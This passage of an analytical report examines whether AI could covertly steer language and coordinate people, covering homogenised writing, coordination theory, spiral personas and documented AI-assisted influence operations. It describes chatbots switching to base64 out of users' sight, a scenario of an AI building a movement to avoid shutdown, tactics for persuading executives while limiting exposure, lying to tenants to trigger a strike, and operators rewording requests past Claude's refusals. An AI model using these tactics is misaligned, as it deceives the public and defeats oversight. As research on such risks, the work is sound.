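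The prediction is less certain than it sounds. For the stories, it relies on a statistical model that goes back 20 months in a series of only 83 months. The estimates of AI use are also uncertain because they come from a detector called Binoculars, which gave scientific abstracts similar scores before and after a chatbot revised them (Geng and Trotta, 2025, *Human-LLM Coevolution*).

An experiment by Sourati and colleagues provides firmer evidence. They had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The rewriting typically reduced the variation in complexity by between a fifth and a half, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. A program that guessed writers' political affiliation from their text also labelled them Democrats more often after the rewriting, even when they were Republicans. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all had this effect, which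 suggests that the cause lies in how companies generally train them. However, the program was reacting to style, and this change in style does not necessarily change readers' opinions.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and reached a different conclusion. They found that vocabulary became about 19 percent more varied between the papers of 2021 to 2023 and those of 2024 to 2026, and that sentence lengths did not become more uniform.

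The two studies may both be right, because most of these measures describe variety within a single paper, while Sourati and colleagues compared texts with one another. If every scientist asks the same chatbot for a richer vocabulary, each paper becomes more varied but the papers become more alike. In their one comparison between papers, Kosch and colleagues counted the four-word phrases that different papers shared. Shared phrases became slightly more common from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and returned to their earlier level in 2026. So the evidence that writing is becoming more uniform is decent for text that models have rewritten, but mixed for published writing as a whole.

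Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the University of Southern California study, told Axios that even people who don't use AI are starting to write like it. That would be the best available evidence for the sixth condition, but the study can't establish it because nobody knows which writers used a chatbot. In a separate opinion paper, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), members of the same team argue that AI also makes thinking more uniform, but variation in the complexity of Reddit stories is weak evidence of how uniformly people think.

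### When a word starts to sound like AI

People stop using a word if it makes them look bad. Geng and Trotta tracked word use in the abstracts of 1.29 million scientific papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified words such as "intricate", "realm", "pivotal" and "showcasing" as signs of ChatGPT's writing. Use of these words, and of "delve", began to fall almost at once. ChatGPT also favours "significant" and "additionally", but these words are too common to arouse suspicion, and their use continued to rise.

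Geng and Trotta conclude that authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that had acquired a bad reputation. Other researchers suggested that "delve" declined because a new model, GPT-4o, used it less. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But GPT-4 Turbo, which also used the word much less than GPT-4 did, had been available since late 2023. Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from word counts alone how much each contributed.

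Later data from CHI papers show that the reversal can be complete. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Intricate", "realm" and "showcase" also rose and fell. Yet "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23, and "nuance" and "enhance" stayed common. Of 17 marker words that Kosch and colleagues checked, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026.

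People do not always use a habit less once it is known as a sign of AI writing. The long dash is perhaps the best-known sign, and the chief AI instructor at the Poynter Institute for Media Studies told Axios that he now tries to avoid it for that reason. But dashes were more common in the 2026 CHI papers than in any earlier year, at 2.08 per 1,000 words, up from 1.21 the year before. Kosch and colleagues caution that this is a single year's result. The habits people notice may also be changing from words to sentence patterns, such as antithesis, which *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) documents in papers on language technology.

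This backlash would hinder an AI that tried to spread a conspicuous word. If people recognised "relocation" as the chatbots' word for eviction, using it would make a speaker sound careless or dishonest. Common words are safer for covert steering because people hardly notice changes in their use. The use of "is" and "are" in abstracts has been declining since ChatGPT's release, and that is unlikely to embarrass any author. But a word people don't notice may also do little to change their minds.

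### Drift without a planner

Backlash depends on people noticing a change and disliking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of correction could weaken until culture drifts away from human interests, even if no AI or company wants that.

Ideas, customs and values can be seen as variants that compete to be copied. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, while others exploit human weaknesses. So far, every variant has needed people to carry it. This has limited the damage from harmful ones, because a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear along with it. If AI systems also create, select and pass on ideas, a variant can spread because it is easy for them to reproduce. Software can also try out new variants faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

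Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of instructions can bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, which another company made. A pattern can therefore spread between unrelated models through public text. But Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually suppress it successfully by adjusting their models.

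The broader argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure whether culture is already drifting this way. The argument is most convincing if AI also replaces people in the economy and government, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. As long as ideas have effects only when people act on them, some of the old protection remains. Even so, drift is more plausible than the strong form of the steering hypothesis, because it requires neither secrecy nor a plan that survives every update.

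Drift and deliberate steering could put the same words into the same newspapers, so counting words is not enough to tell them apart. It would help to know which words are changing, because drift should affect harmless words as well as loaded ones, while a steerer would concentrate on subjects it had a stake in and consistently favour one side. Even a consistent slant does not prove there is a plan, as the Democratic-sounding rewrites from three competing companies show. Timing might also help. If a model's habits made a word more common, the change should follow the release of new models, but a campaign might begin before a vote and end soon after it.

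The most informative test may be for developers to train the AI against a word it favors. If the preference is only a habit, it should weaken, as the preference for "delve" did. An AI that was steering people would bring the word back or replace it with another that had the same slant, much as the confederates in the naming game kept using their name whatever their partners said. By these standards, the marker words studied so far look like drift, since they are mostly harmless and several declined once people noticed them.

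A company might also discover that its model's habits happen to benefit it and decide not to correct them, which would fall between accidental drift and deliberate steering. The published text would look exactly like drift, and only the company's records or employees could reveal the decision.

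## From shared language to coordinated action

Suppose an assistant has persuaded ten million people that rents are too high. If they all vote for rent control, their votes add up even if none of them knows what the others think. But in a rent strike, each tenant needs some assurance that the others will join, because a tenant who stops paying alone will probably lose the flat, while a whole building that stops paying may get a lower rent.

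The seventh condition, that separate changes of mind turn into joint action, is therefore easy to meet for some goals and hard for others. Votes and purchases mostly add up without coordination, while strikes, boycotts, bank runs and revolts depend on what people expect one another to do. A shared vocabulary may make these expectations easier to form, but it doesn't create them, since English speakers share nearly all their words and rarely act together.

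### What people need in order to act together

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reports asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to expect the others to pick it. An assistant could create focal points because it can give the same answer to everyone who asks. If tenants across a city asked when to stop paying rent and it always suggested the first of March, they would have a shared date without having met. They would strike on that date only if they already wanted to and each expected the others to have received the same answer.

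This expectation is part of common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998) that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems. He uses this to explain why ceremonies support those in power and why people sit in circles to talk, where each can see that the others are listening. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, he describes a soap opera that affected villagers when they heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings. It seemed to affect them only when each listener knew that others had heard it too.

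Without common knowledge, even a view that everyone holds may have no effect. *Common Knowledge*, an online essay, gives the example of North Korea, where every citizen might privately think the regime is terrible but can't be sure that the others agree. *The problem with common knowledge*, a review of a book by Steven Pinker, applies the idea to Joe Biden's poor performance in the 2024 presidential debate. Polls suggest that many voters already considered him unfit and that the debate did not persuade many more. But everyone knew that everyone else had seen the debate, and he withdrew four weeks later.

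Conversations with an assistant are private, which makes them a poor source of common knowledge. An assistant could persuade every tenant in a building while each thought they were the only one. To get them to act together, it would have to tell them what their neighbours thought or encourage them to share their views publicly, which would make the movement visible. People usually need to be open about their plans to act jointly, so the seventh condition conflicts with the eighth, secrecy. Both can be met only if the system hides just its role and its goal. The tenants could then organise openly without knowing that the assistant had prompted them to, or why.

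People know that many others use the same assistant. If they assume it gives everyone the same answer, they may expect others to have seen that answer too, somewhat as they would with a television broadcast. The more an assistant tailors its answers to each user, the less reasonable this assumption becomes.

### How one person can stop a riot

Even when people can see one another, small differences between them can decide whether they act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose 100 people are in a square. One will riot alone (a threshold of 0), another will join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

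If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one participant. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is a short equation. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share with thresholds no higher than *x*, then

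*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The riot stops growing when this produces the same number twice in a row. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. He increased the spread but kept the average the same, so the average person was no more willing to riot. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

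By the same equation, if the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, about four people in 100 riot. If the average falls to 24.5, nearly everyone does. But if the average starts at 35, lowering it by half a point leaves the number of rioters close to zero. An AI that shifted attitudes enough to lower the average threshold by half a point could therefore cause an uprising or have no visible effect, depending on how close the population already was to its tipping point.

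This makes the outcome hard to predict from opinion polls, which mostly report averages. The outcome may also differ between crowds in the same city. If the city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and each crowd is a random sample of 100 people, about half of all crowds will have at most one rioter, because someone near the start of the chain is missing. Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter considers a person with a threshold of 50 percent who sees 48 of 100 people rioting. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and friends count double, the share feels like 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins.

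In the example, an AI that knew every threshold could turn a riot of one into a riot of 100 by making a single person slightly bolder. Assistants may be well placed to learn about thresholds, since people can ask them whether to join a strike. But the AI would have to tell a threshold of 1 from a threshold of 2, and know who could see whom.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that large groups may be easier to predict than this suggests. In their simulations, people made errors 3 percent of the time on average, either joining too early or failing to join when their threshold was met. With fixed thresholds at Granovetter's critical point and no errors, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the 100-person groups, and the riot failed in the rest. With errors, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone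 always joined by mistake when the riot would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

In a large population, then, no single person is likely to be essential, and the general level of interest matters more. This makes covert steering more plausible, because an assistant can shift general interest more easily than it can measure individual thresholds. However, the errors also led some groups to riot unexpectedly, despite having too few instigators. Both papers use simplified models and do not test them on real crowds.

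Thresholds also depend on what people can see. Private persuasion makes people more willing to join, but somebody still has to go first in public, unless the operator of a swarm of AI accounts fakes the first few participants.

### Coordination by private advice

Private conversations can coordinate people in another way, if the same adviser talks to all of them. The game theorist Robert Aumann described the principle in the 1970s. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, are quarrelling over a shared driveway, and each can give way or insist. The first number in each cell is A's gain, and the second is B's.

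| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each neighbour would like to insist while the other gives way, but both get nothing if they both insist. A mediator picks one of the other three outcomes at random, with equal chances, and privately tells each neighbour what to do.

If the mediator tells A to insist, A knows B has been told to give way. Insisting then earns A 7 and giving way earns 6, so A insists. If the mediator tells A to give way, B is equally likely to have been told to insist or to give way. Giving way then earns A an average of 4 (6 if B gives way, 2 if B insists), while insisting earns an average of 3.5 (7 if B gives way, 0 if B insists), so A gives way. The same reasoning applies to B. Each neighbour earns 5 on average with the mediator. They would each average about 4.7 if both chose at random in the best way available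 without a mediator, and 4.5 if they tossed a coin in public to decide who insists.

The scheme works because the advice is private. If A learned that B was going to give way, A would always insist. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* compares the arrangement to faulty traffic lights, where a driver who sees green can't be sure the other road has red.

An assistant that both neighbours consult could play the mediator, and they would not need to share any vocabulary or know that they used the same assistant. But Aumann's players know the three outcomes, their odds, and that the other player is getting advice too, which is why following the advice makes sense to them. People who did not know about the scheme would need another reason to comply, such as trust, which an assistant could perhaps earn by being right. If it told A to insist a dozen times in a row and B gave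 way each time, A might follow its advice without asking how it could predict what B would do.

Even people who understand such a scheme don't reliably follow it. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) had participants play a game of this type with either public or private recommendations. How often participants followed the recommendations varied significantly between and within the two versions, although both offered the same expected earnings.

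Real mediators also have to do more than give advice. Sugaya's *The Characterization of the Limit Correlated Equilibrium Payoff Set with General Monitoring* gives the example of AC-Treuhand, a company that served business cartels. It distributed the agreed market shares, collected and checked the members' data, calculated who had deviated and calmed disputes, and the members knew exactly what it was for.

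An assistant acting as a covert mediator could try to start a rent strike with a simpler trick. If each of 100 tenants will strike once 50 others do, the assistant can tell every tenant that most of their neighbours have decided to strike. The claim is false when the first tenant hears it, but becomes true if enough tenants believe it. The trick could fail if the first tenant asks a neighbour who has heard nothing about a strike.

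### Codes that only some people know

Some people already use language to coordinate in secret. A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most listeners but has an extra meaning for a particular group. In his 2003 State of the Union address, for example, US President George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power", which many evangelical Christians would have recognised from a hymn. Members of a group can also use in-group terms to signal whom to trust, or when to act, without outsiders noticing.

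Such a code coordinates only the people who know it, and they know they are receiving a message. This makes it useful for a conspiracy but not for directing people without their knowledge. An AI could teach the code to more people, but if it taught millions, some of them would be journalists who could report it.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes these codes from covert dog whistles, which influence people who don't notice them. In an experiment, the political scientists Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked some Americans about prisons for "violent criminals" and others about prisons for "violent inner city criminals". White respondents' racial attitudes predicted their answers much more strongly when the question included "inner city". The phrase gave more weight to attitudes people already had, so it can push people with different attitudes in opposite directions. A covert dog whistle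 is therefore a form of framing, and people don't learn from it what others will do.

### The spiral personas

The closest observed case of chatbots drawing strangers into a common activity comes from 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes searching hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand to find out what chatbots were getting their most devoted users to do. Many of these users were posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be self-aware and kept returning to a quasi-religious idea called "the Spiral". Lopez calls these characters spiral personas.

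Hardly any cases date from before January 2025. They multiplied at the beginning of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. OpenAI's sycophantic update came about three weeks later, so it can't have started the increase. Lopez suspects an update from 27 March, and thinks a feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations may have contributed.

Typically, a user announced that their chatbot had "awakened" and began posting long texts that it had mostly written. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), a later article by Lopez, the persona and the user then began a project in about 30 percent of cases. Some spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on a newer model. Others made "spores", collections of text that describe one persona in enough detail for a user to recreate it in a new chat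 or on another company's model. Many published manifestos, often explicitly to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

Users also carried messages between chatbots by copying a persona's text to Reddit and pasting the replies back. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one user commented. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a standard text encoding that looks like gibberish, so the users were presumably no longer following the conversation. Lopez decoded the messages and found a rule against lethal force, along with a publicity plan that called for three short posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and several roles for recruits.

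These people had adopted an unusual vocabulary, such as "the Flame" for a chatbot's self-awareness and "the Ache" for its lack of continuity between chats, and many of them acted on it, which no study of "delve" has found. But they knew they were promoting AI personas and said so in public, so this was not covert steering in the full sense. The vocabulary was also so strange that ordinary Reddit communities quickly shut the posts down. The users then gathered in their own forums, where they could see that others shared their beliefs. We would expect this from Chwe's theory, because their private chats could not provide common knowledge.

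Lopez's method can establish that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because people who post constantly are easier to find than those who lost interest after a day. Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Without a comparison group, these factors may only describe the people who post in such forums. Lopez also found few complete transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the persona or the user first suggested a project.

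### The AI, the user or the text

Lopez thinks the persona is the agent and the language model is mostly the material it runs on. The main evidence is that people with very different interests posted about the same themes. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) objects that the models had learned from much of the same text and that users were copying one another's seeds, so similar results are not independent evidence. It adds that GPT-4o started most of the cases while other models mainly continued them, which suggests that the model's training mattered a great deal. It proposes training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on the spiral texts, and asking both neutral questions about the gap between chats. If both produced something like "the Ache", copying from those texts could not be the whole explanation.

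*Persona Parasitology* argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, which can pass through both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona might then be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it harmed people. Nobody has to want the pattern to spread, because chats that encourage users to share them are shared more often and so become more common. The essay predicts that by late 2026 the pattern should have split into distinct variants, such as one suited to Reddit and another to long private relationships. If it still looked uniform, that would count against the theory.

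A reader who replied to Lopez's essay thinks the users' beliefs explain most of their behavior. The reader argued that someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help, and that calling this an infection is like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez answered that altruism was only part of the motive, because the chatbots had also made the users feel more important.

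These explanations can be combined. GPT-4o's training made such characters likely, the users' beliefs led them to post the texts, and the texts that people copied most became the most common. We can't tell from public posts how much each contributed. Complete transcripts would help by showing who first brought up spreading the message.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned for its return, and the company brought it back within days. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described getting many private messages asking for the model's return, a number of them clearly written by GPT-4o, and found it "a bit hair raising".

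Lopez at first thought GPT-4o was lucky to have such loyal supporters, but later became less sure. A simpler explanation is that people were attached to the model and used it to write their complaints, as they did for other writing. Lopez's evidence doesn't show that GPT-4o planned its own rescue.

The campaign was also unusually easy to coordinate. Everyone lost the model at the same time and could see others complaining, the demand was obvious, and sending a message took almost no effort. Nobody had to wait for others to go first. Strikes and revolts have none of these advantages. The campaign's success was temporary, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. By March, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral.

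Still, pressure from people who were attached to a model had led a company to reverse a decision about it. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would find such people useful.

### A movement as protection

In the "memetic cocoon", a scenario from an online essay, an AI uses this possibility as a strategy. The scenario assumes that the AI can plan far ahead and influence people well, but runs only in a few large data centres and can't escape by copying itself elsewhere. If it tried to seize factories or power stations, it would run a serious risk of being noticed and shut down. It therefore begins by building a religious, political or social movement to protect itself.

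The AI's early messages might be funny or ironic, so that nobody takes them seriously. The company that owns it would profit from its devoted users, and so have a reason to tolerate them. Followers would then produce something the rest of the economy needed, until switching off the AI seemed unthinkable. Only then would the AI pursue its real goals openly. Believers could take its spiritual claims literally, more sceptical supporters could treat them as a metaphor for a successful partnership, and cynics could conclude that the AI was going to win and that they had better join.

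The essay calls its own scenario very uncertain. The scenario requires the AI to remain at this middle level of ability for a long time, because a more capable one could take control directly, without followers. If many companies had such systems, one of them would probably try something faster.

However, a movement explains coordination more convincingly than steering by vocabulary does. Its meetings, symbols and visible members create common knowledge, and only the AI's final goal has to stay secret. But opponents can also see the movement, and may organise against it long before it is strong enough to protect anything.

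### Winning a few people instead of many

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could begin with far fewer people. It could help several ambitious politicians and put more effort into those who made progress. Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon each gained control of a country, so the essay concludes that doing so takes no more than human ability. Even if they were lucky, it argues, an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help to cause one. The first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect good things from their own systems and whose models write software that runs almost everywhere.

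In one sense, slightly superhuman persuasion already exists. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results of the contest between AI and expert persuaders definitive, at least for text. But participants in that contest gave up little or nothing by changing their minds, unlike an executive persuaded to hand over a company, and most of the effect had faded months later. The historical examples are also a biased sample, since most people who tried to become dictators failed and are now forgotten. The essay began as a reply to a friend who argued that societies notice new ways of gaining power and push back, but a few successes don't refute that argument.

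One reader of the essay suggested a more modest version, in which a likeable AI could bring together about five people who would never otherwise have worked together. They would have different skills, so one might be a security expert and another might be good with politicians. They would trust one another because they all trusted the AI. This resembles Aumann's mediator, although the team members would know they were cooperating.

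How hard it is to win over a few people depends on whether the AI needs all of them or only one. If it has a 50 percent chance with each of five people, it will win over at least one about 97 percent of the time, but all five only about 3 percent of the time. Many important decisions need several people to agree, such as a chief executive, a board and the engineers who carry out the decision.

Approaching more people also increases the risk of exposure. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI approaches 20 people and has a 20 percent chance of persuading each, with each outcome independent of the others. It is almost certain to persuade at least one. But if each person it fails to persuade has a one in ten chance of noticing the attempt and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 81 percent. A subtle AI, however, would presumably never make a request that anyone could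 report.

Influence over one executive may leave no trace except in a private chat history, while a shift among millions of people can show up in surveys and published text. The AI would also get better feedback, because it could learn within days whether the executive had signed the order.

But an executive can resign, fall ill or start listening to someone else, while a change in public opinion does not depend on any one person. Leaders also need other people to obey them. In a passage quoted in *From weddings to football*, Chwe writes that he is more likely to support an authority "the more others support it". A leader who gave strange orders could lose that support as soon as people saw one another hesitate.

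An AI might win over a few people who can act while making the public slightly less inclined to object. The public would only have to not resist, which is much easier to arrange than coordinated action such as a rent strike.

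## Influence campaigns and deceptions carried out with AI so far

Governments, political groups and marketing firms already use AI to influence people in secret. An influence operation is an organised effort to change opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Much of the public evidence on how these operations use AI comes from the companies whose models the operators used, because those companies can read the operators' instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, though this includes scams and hacking. The cases are a real-world test of reach, feedback and secrecy, which are three conditions in the chain.

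### How an operation works

An influence operation starts with someone who wants a result, such as a client who wants a minister to look popular. The operators invent personas, write and post messages as those personas, reply to other users and measure the response. AI now does some of the work at every stage and most of the writing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that served clients in several countries through more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. The business used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to give each account a consistent personality and political leaning, write its comments in the right language and draft prompts for image generators. It also used Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, answer or ignore a post, and Anthropic considered this the new part of the operation.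 According to The Hacker News (2025), the accounts responded with humour and sarcasm when people accused them of being bots.

Posting is largely a technical problem because platforms look for accounts that behave suspiciously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Turkish company's election platform aimed at Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build software for about a thousand fake X accounts. The software made each account act like an ordinary user for a while before using it in the campaign, and kept changing the account's internet address. In Bangladesh, one man ran a script that requested invented news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Other software turned the output into videos and scheduled them on YouTube up to a month ahead.

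These campaigns are weakest at measuring their effects. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views that its own fake accounts had produced, and somebody requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Such figures may impress a client, but a system that learned from them would learn only how to get more activity from its own fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who planned to test different topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, which is closer to real feedback but would still measure only engagement. None of the operators in these cases is known to have surveyed an audience to find out whether its opinions had changed.

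People still chose the goals and usually the message. A Kenyan operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. An operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates loaded hundreds of sessions with a file instructing Claude to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood.

The models' refusals slowed some of these people but did not stop them. When Claude refused to help with parts of the Malaysian project, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

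### How far the messages travelled

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far content spreads, but not whether it persuaded anyone. Category One means the content stayed on one platform without reaching outsiders, and Category Four means mainstream media picked it up. The table includes two more OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

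| Operation | Reported by | Size | Audience found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | OpenAI | Two groups of ChatGPT users | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
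| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Similar videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | About 300 fake accounts | Several platforms, influence on policy unconfirmed | 3 |
| Russian-run "International Burke Institute" | OpenAI | A fake research institute with social media accounts | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
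| Russian articles on African politics | OpenAI | One ChatGPT account | African news sites published the articles | Low 4 |

The ratings are not strictly comparable because OpenAI reserves Category Three for content that reaches several communities on several platforms, whereas Anthropic gave it to the Bangladeshi operation despite finding no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI also has a stake in one of these cases, because the Chinese campaigns attacked data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI acknowledges that Americans have real concerns about electricity prices and that the campaign does not appear to have shifted opinion.

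The African articles got the highest rating in the table, although the operation behind them was simple. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The operator sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which can suggest AI writing. In an article on one Ghanaian site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence.

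A user from a Russian network called Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. The most likely explanation for the gap is the size of the accounts' audiences, though six tweets can't prove much and their wording differed. Consistent with this, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made other campaigns faster and larger, but that the quality of their material remained low.

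Operators who already control a media outlet don't have this problem. People working for Russian state media used Claude as inexpensive editorial help to write articles, captions and broadcast scripts, and at least some of the text went on air.

Low engagement also doesn't prove that an operation failed, because view counts wouldn't show whether it swayed a small audience or silenced a critic. The UAE operation wrote testimony for two people to deliver to diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that tried to silence dissidents, partly by reporting them to platforms for invented offences. OpenAI found that X had restricted one target's account, but couldn't confirm why.

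The public evidence for some systems is little more than a description. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system for profiling individuals and sending them tailored messages from realistic personas. The documents mention profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building such a network. Companies that sell influence have a reason to exaggerate, and nobody has published a measurement of the system's effect on anyone's opinion.

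### A slogan with one word changed

The case closest to steering by vocabulary involves the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Anthropic linked the group to an operation in which several people used the same AI agent platform. The operators filled the agent's long-term memory files with approved sources, lists of banned words and advice on avoiding detection, so it could keep producing material in the group's language without a person directing each session.

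Most of this material replaced the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom", with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". The operation's early Instagram posts deliberately avoided naming the group, so a reader might have taken the altered slogan, a loaded phrase, for a neutral one.

But Iranians know the original, so many would have noticed the change. Anthropic could not confirm how much real engagement the accounts attracted, and nobody has checked whether anyone took up the new wording. The memory files made it easy to use the same words everywhere, but they also gave investigators a written record of the plan.

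The same operation also impersonated a real activist. Its operators had the agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation. Anthropic reports no measure of whether this worked better than a thousand strangers on X, though it may have, because the contacts already trusted the activist.

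### Planting material for chatbots to find

An operator can also try to influence the AI assistants that people consult, instead of running fake accounts. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, seems to have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it is meant to influence AI systems. Its articles could end up in training data, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web. Some users devoted to the spiral personas published manifestos in the hope that they would enter training data.

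Studies disagree on how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site.

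Much of the difference probably comes from the questions each study asked. NewsGuard started from claims the network was known to promote, and in some prompts it treated the claim as true or asked for help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable sources have written little on a subject. If so, flooding the web has little effect on well-covered topics but can work on obscure ones, where framing also tends to have the most influence. Neither study measured whether people who read the answers changed their minds.

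Developers can also easily block a network whose name is known. The Malaysian operation's news site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source, so a chatbot that cited the site would have presented them as independent Malaysian reporting.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView to try to measure persuasion. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the study's design and analyses 1,532 of the AI accounts' comments, posted in 1,515 discussions.

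The researchers used three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the discussion. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every discussion, the software generated 16 candidate replies, used a language model to pick the winner in a tournament, and posted it after a random delay. The researchers also told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

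The researchers claimed in a draft, *Can AI change your view?*, that the AI accounts had earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers withdrew the draft, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

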